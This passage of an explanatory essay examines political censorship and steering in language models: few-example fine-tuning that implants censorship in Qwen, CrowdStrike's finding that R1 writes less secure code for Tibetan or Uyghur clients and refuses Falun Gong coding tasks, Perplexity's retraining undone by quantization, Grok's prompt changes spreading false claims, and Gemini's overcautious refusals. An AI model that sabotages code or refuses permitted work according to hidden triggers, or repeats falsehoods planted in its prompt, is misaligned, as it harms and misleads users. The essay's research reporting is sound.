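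Missing reasoning could itself make answers worse, but the evidence that it causes refusals is limited. Rager's team removed the reasoning from R1's replies to 100 harmless questions, and the model refused only three.

Teaching a model this behaviour takes very few examples. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 10 stock answers, the model gave censored answers to 82 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 the rate was 95.5 per cent. Replacing the 10 stock answers with 10 plain refusals raised the rate from 82 to 98.5 per cent, perhaps because the refusals all used the same sentence. The number of examples needed is close to the hundred or so slanted answers that can give a model a political leaning, and far below the thousands of documents needed to implant a false fact.

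The 30 stock answers had little effect on standard test scores. The model scored 81.2 per cent on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 84.6 for a model trained without them, and its score on graduate-level science rose slightly. But the censorship spread to sensitive Chinese subjects that the stock answers hadn't covered. The model also became more likely to answer ordinary questions about biology, chemistry and physics without reasoning. Those answers weren't necessarily wrong, though Huang and colleagues' work on refusal training shows how much accuracy a reasoning model can lose when it learns to skip its reasoning.

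### Sensitive words and insecure code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that political restrictions might also affect programming. The researchers ran the full R1 model without DeepSeek's filters and gave it 50 coding tasks, such as connecting to a database. They varied only the client named in the system prompt, for example a financial institution in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The client should make no difference to how one writes secure code. They collected 30,250 answers per model, from five attempts at each task with each of 121 versions of the prompt.

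A second language model rated each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). In a check against a person's ratings of 85 answers, the model was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

The share of R1's code that was vulnerable rose from 19 per cent when no client was mentioned to 27.2 per cent when the client was an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this relative change as an increase of almost 50 per cent. It amounts to about 8 more vulnerable programs in every 100.

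Each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 of them, against 47 or 48 in the baseline if that also rests on 250. Treating the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.038,

and the observed difference of 0.082 is a little over two standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about 3 times in 100. CrowdStrike compared 120 prompts with the baseline, so a few such gaps would be likely even if the client made no difference, and the headline figure appears to be the largest. The company reports that several prompts had statistically significant effects, but doesn't mention any correction for the number of comparisons. Its better evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code, since chance wouldn't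 pick out that group of subjects.

In a follow-up example, the researchers asked R1 several times for a website for a Uyghur community group, and every version had severe flaws. One had a working sign-up form, but anyone could open its administrator's page without logging in. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were less serious.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, including pieces of code, and then replied that it couldn't help. Because no filter was running, this behaviour must come from the weights. The refusals are easier to attribute to political restrictions than the insecure code is, because they closely resemble R1's behaviour in other studies.

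CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code on purpose. It suggests that training on the party's positions may have given R1 negative associations with certain groups, which then affected the code it writes. That would resemble emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code became hostile in conversation. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

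Other explanations fit too. R1 often drops its reasoning when a subject is sensitive, and CrowdStrike's baseline figures show that reasoning models tend to write more secure code. Shorter reasoning might therefore explain the whole effect. Researchers could check this by comparing the length of the reasoning with and without the sensitive words. The model may also have learned from small activist groups' real websites, many of which may be poorly secured. A prompt about a Kurdish or Basque group would help test that. The list of clients did include one run by the Islamic State, which is sensitive everywhere, but the report doesn't give its result.

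CrowdStrike sells security products, and the page that reports this result also advertises them and advises companies to test their coding assistants thoroughly. This commercial interest is a reason to want an outside check, but not to dismiss the result. No independent replication seems to have appeared, and later commentary, such as Uren's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025), relies on CrowdStrike's own figures.

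### Retraining R1 to answer

If political restrictions were lowering R1's general ability, removing them might raise it. Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version called R1 1776 in February 2025. Its experts listed about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. The company built a classifier to find questions on those subjects among the ones its users had agreed to share, and trained R1 on 40,000 prompts in several languages. That averages about 130 per subject, although Perplexity wasn't trying to find the smallest number that would work.

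eWeek describes one change that matters to people with no interest in Chinese politics. Asked how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, the original R1 repeated China's claim to Taiwan and made no forecast. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

According to the model card for *R1 1776*, Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, and its mathematics and reasoning scores were on par with the original R1's. Retraining R1 to remove its political restrictions therefore had no visible effect on its reasoning. The restrictions probably weren't lowering R1's scores much on such tests, which contain hardly any political questions.

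Independent checks of the censorship gave mixed results. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and found no censored answers. They then compared its accuracy on 600 of them with that of the original R1, which they got to answer using their own method. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate. One chose the original's in 58 per cent of cases and the other in 62.5 per cent. This is only moderate evidence, because the judges were language models and the team was comparing R1 1776 with its own method. Still, R1 1776's uncensored answers weren't always correct, and one wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

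Rager and colleagues found that the smaller, 70-billion-weight version answered questions about Tiananmen Square normally when its weights were stored at full precision. When they stored the weights in 8 bits each, a common way to save memory, it refused those questions, as well as questions on nine other groups of topics linked to the Communist Party or Chinese politics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision version but had been running the compressed one in its service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

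One possible reason is that retraining had changed the weights only slightly, and rounding removed part of the change. If so, the retraining had hidden the old behaviour instead of erasing it, as later training often does with implanted beliefs. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes from R1's history that its censorship can be removed, but not easily.

### Steering Grok by prompt

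Elon Musk's company xAI has often changed the politics of its chatbot Grok by rewriting the system prompt. Grok answers users publicly on the social network X, so people notice the changes within hours.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, the false claims appeared for several hours in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as quoted by IT-Online. The company promised to publish its system prompts, add further checks and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers at all hours. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

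In this case the cause is fairly clear, because the company identified it and the false claims appeared and disappeared within hours, much faster than anyone could retrain a model. The instruction concerned one political subject, but it clearly worsened answers about other subjects too.

Two months later xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI removed the posts and apologised. It blamed a faulty update to the software around the model, active for 16 hours, which had restored old instructions and made Grok imitate extremist posts by users. Outsiders can't tell how much the "politically incorrect" line, the other instructions and the users' posts each contributed, though many people had blamed that line alone because of the timing.

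*The New York Times* measured Grok's political drift that summer by asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, according to FlowingData (2025), answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again.

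Individual answers could change completely. When a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, its answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that it then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns.

Grok's case shows that a prompt can quickly change what a model says about politics, and that the change is easy to reverse. But the effect was imprecise. Grok's owner wanted a more conservative chatbot, yet its answers moved left on about 14 of 41 questions. The model's training may have counteracted the prompt on social issues, or the phrase "politically incorrect" may have made its answers more contrarian in general. Graham and colleagues had also found it hard to move a trained model to the right by prompting, although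 they used examples and a different model.

The measurements can't show whether Grok's beliefs changed. They measure the political lean of its answers, not their accuracy, and 41 questions are too few to map its politics in detail. Running old prompts separates their effect from that of retraining only if the underlying model stayed the same. The figures are for the summer of 2025, and xAI has since released newer models.

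### Diversity and neutrality as instructions

Google had run into a similar problem in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of German soldiers from 1943 as people of various races. Google suspended the chatbot's images of people. By its own account, it had tuned the system to show a range of people, which is reasonable when a user asks for a picture of a footballer, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

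President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, cites images of this kind as an example of ideology overriding accuracy. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may build in ideological judgements if a user asks for them or can readily see them, and can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt and test results. The order doesn't set rules for chatbots sold to the public.

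Many political questions have no agreed answer, so one way to measure compliance is to test whether a model treats both sides alike. Anthropic gives its models pairs of requests for the same task from opposing political positions, then has a language model judge whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful. Fortune reports that Claude scored 94 per cent for even-handedness on this test, which Anthropic designed and ran itself. The score measures only how similar the two answers are in quality, so a model that answered both sides equally badly could also do well.
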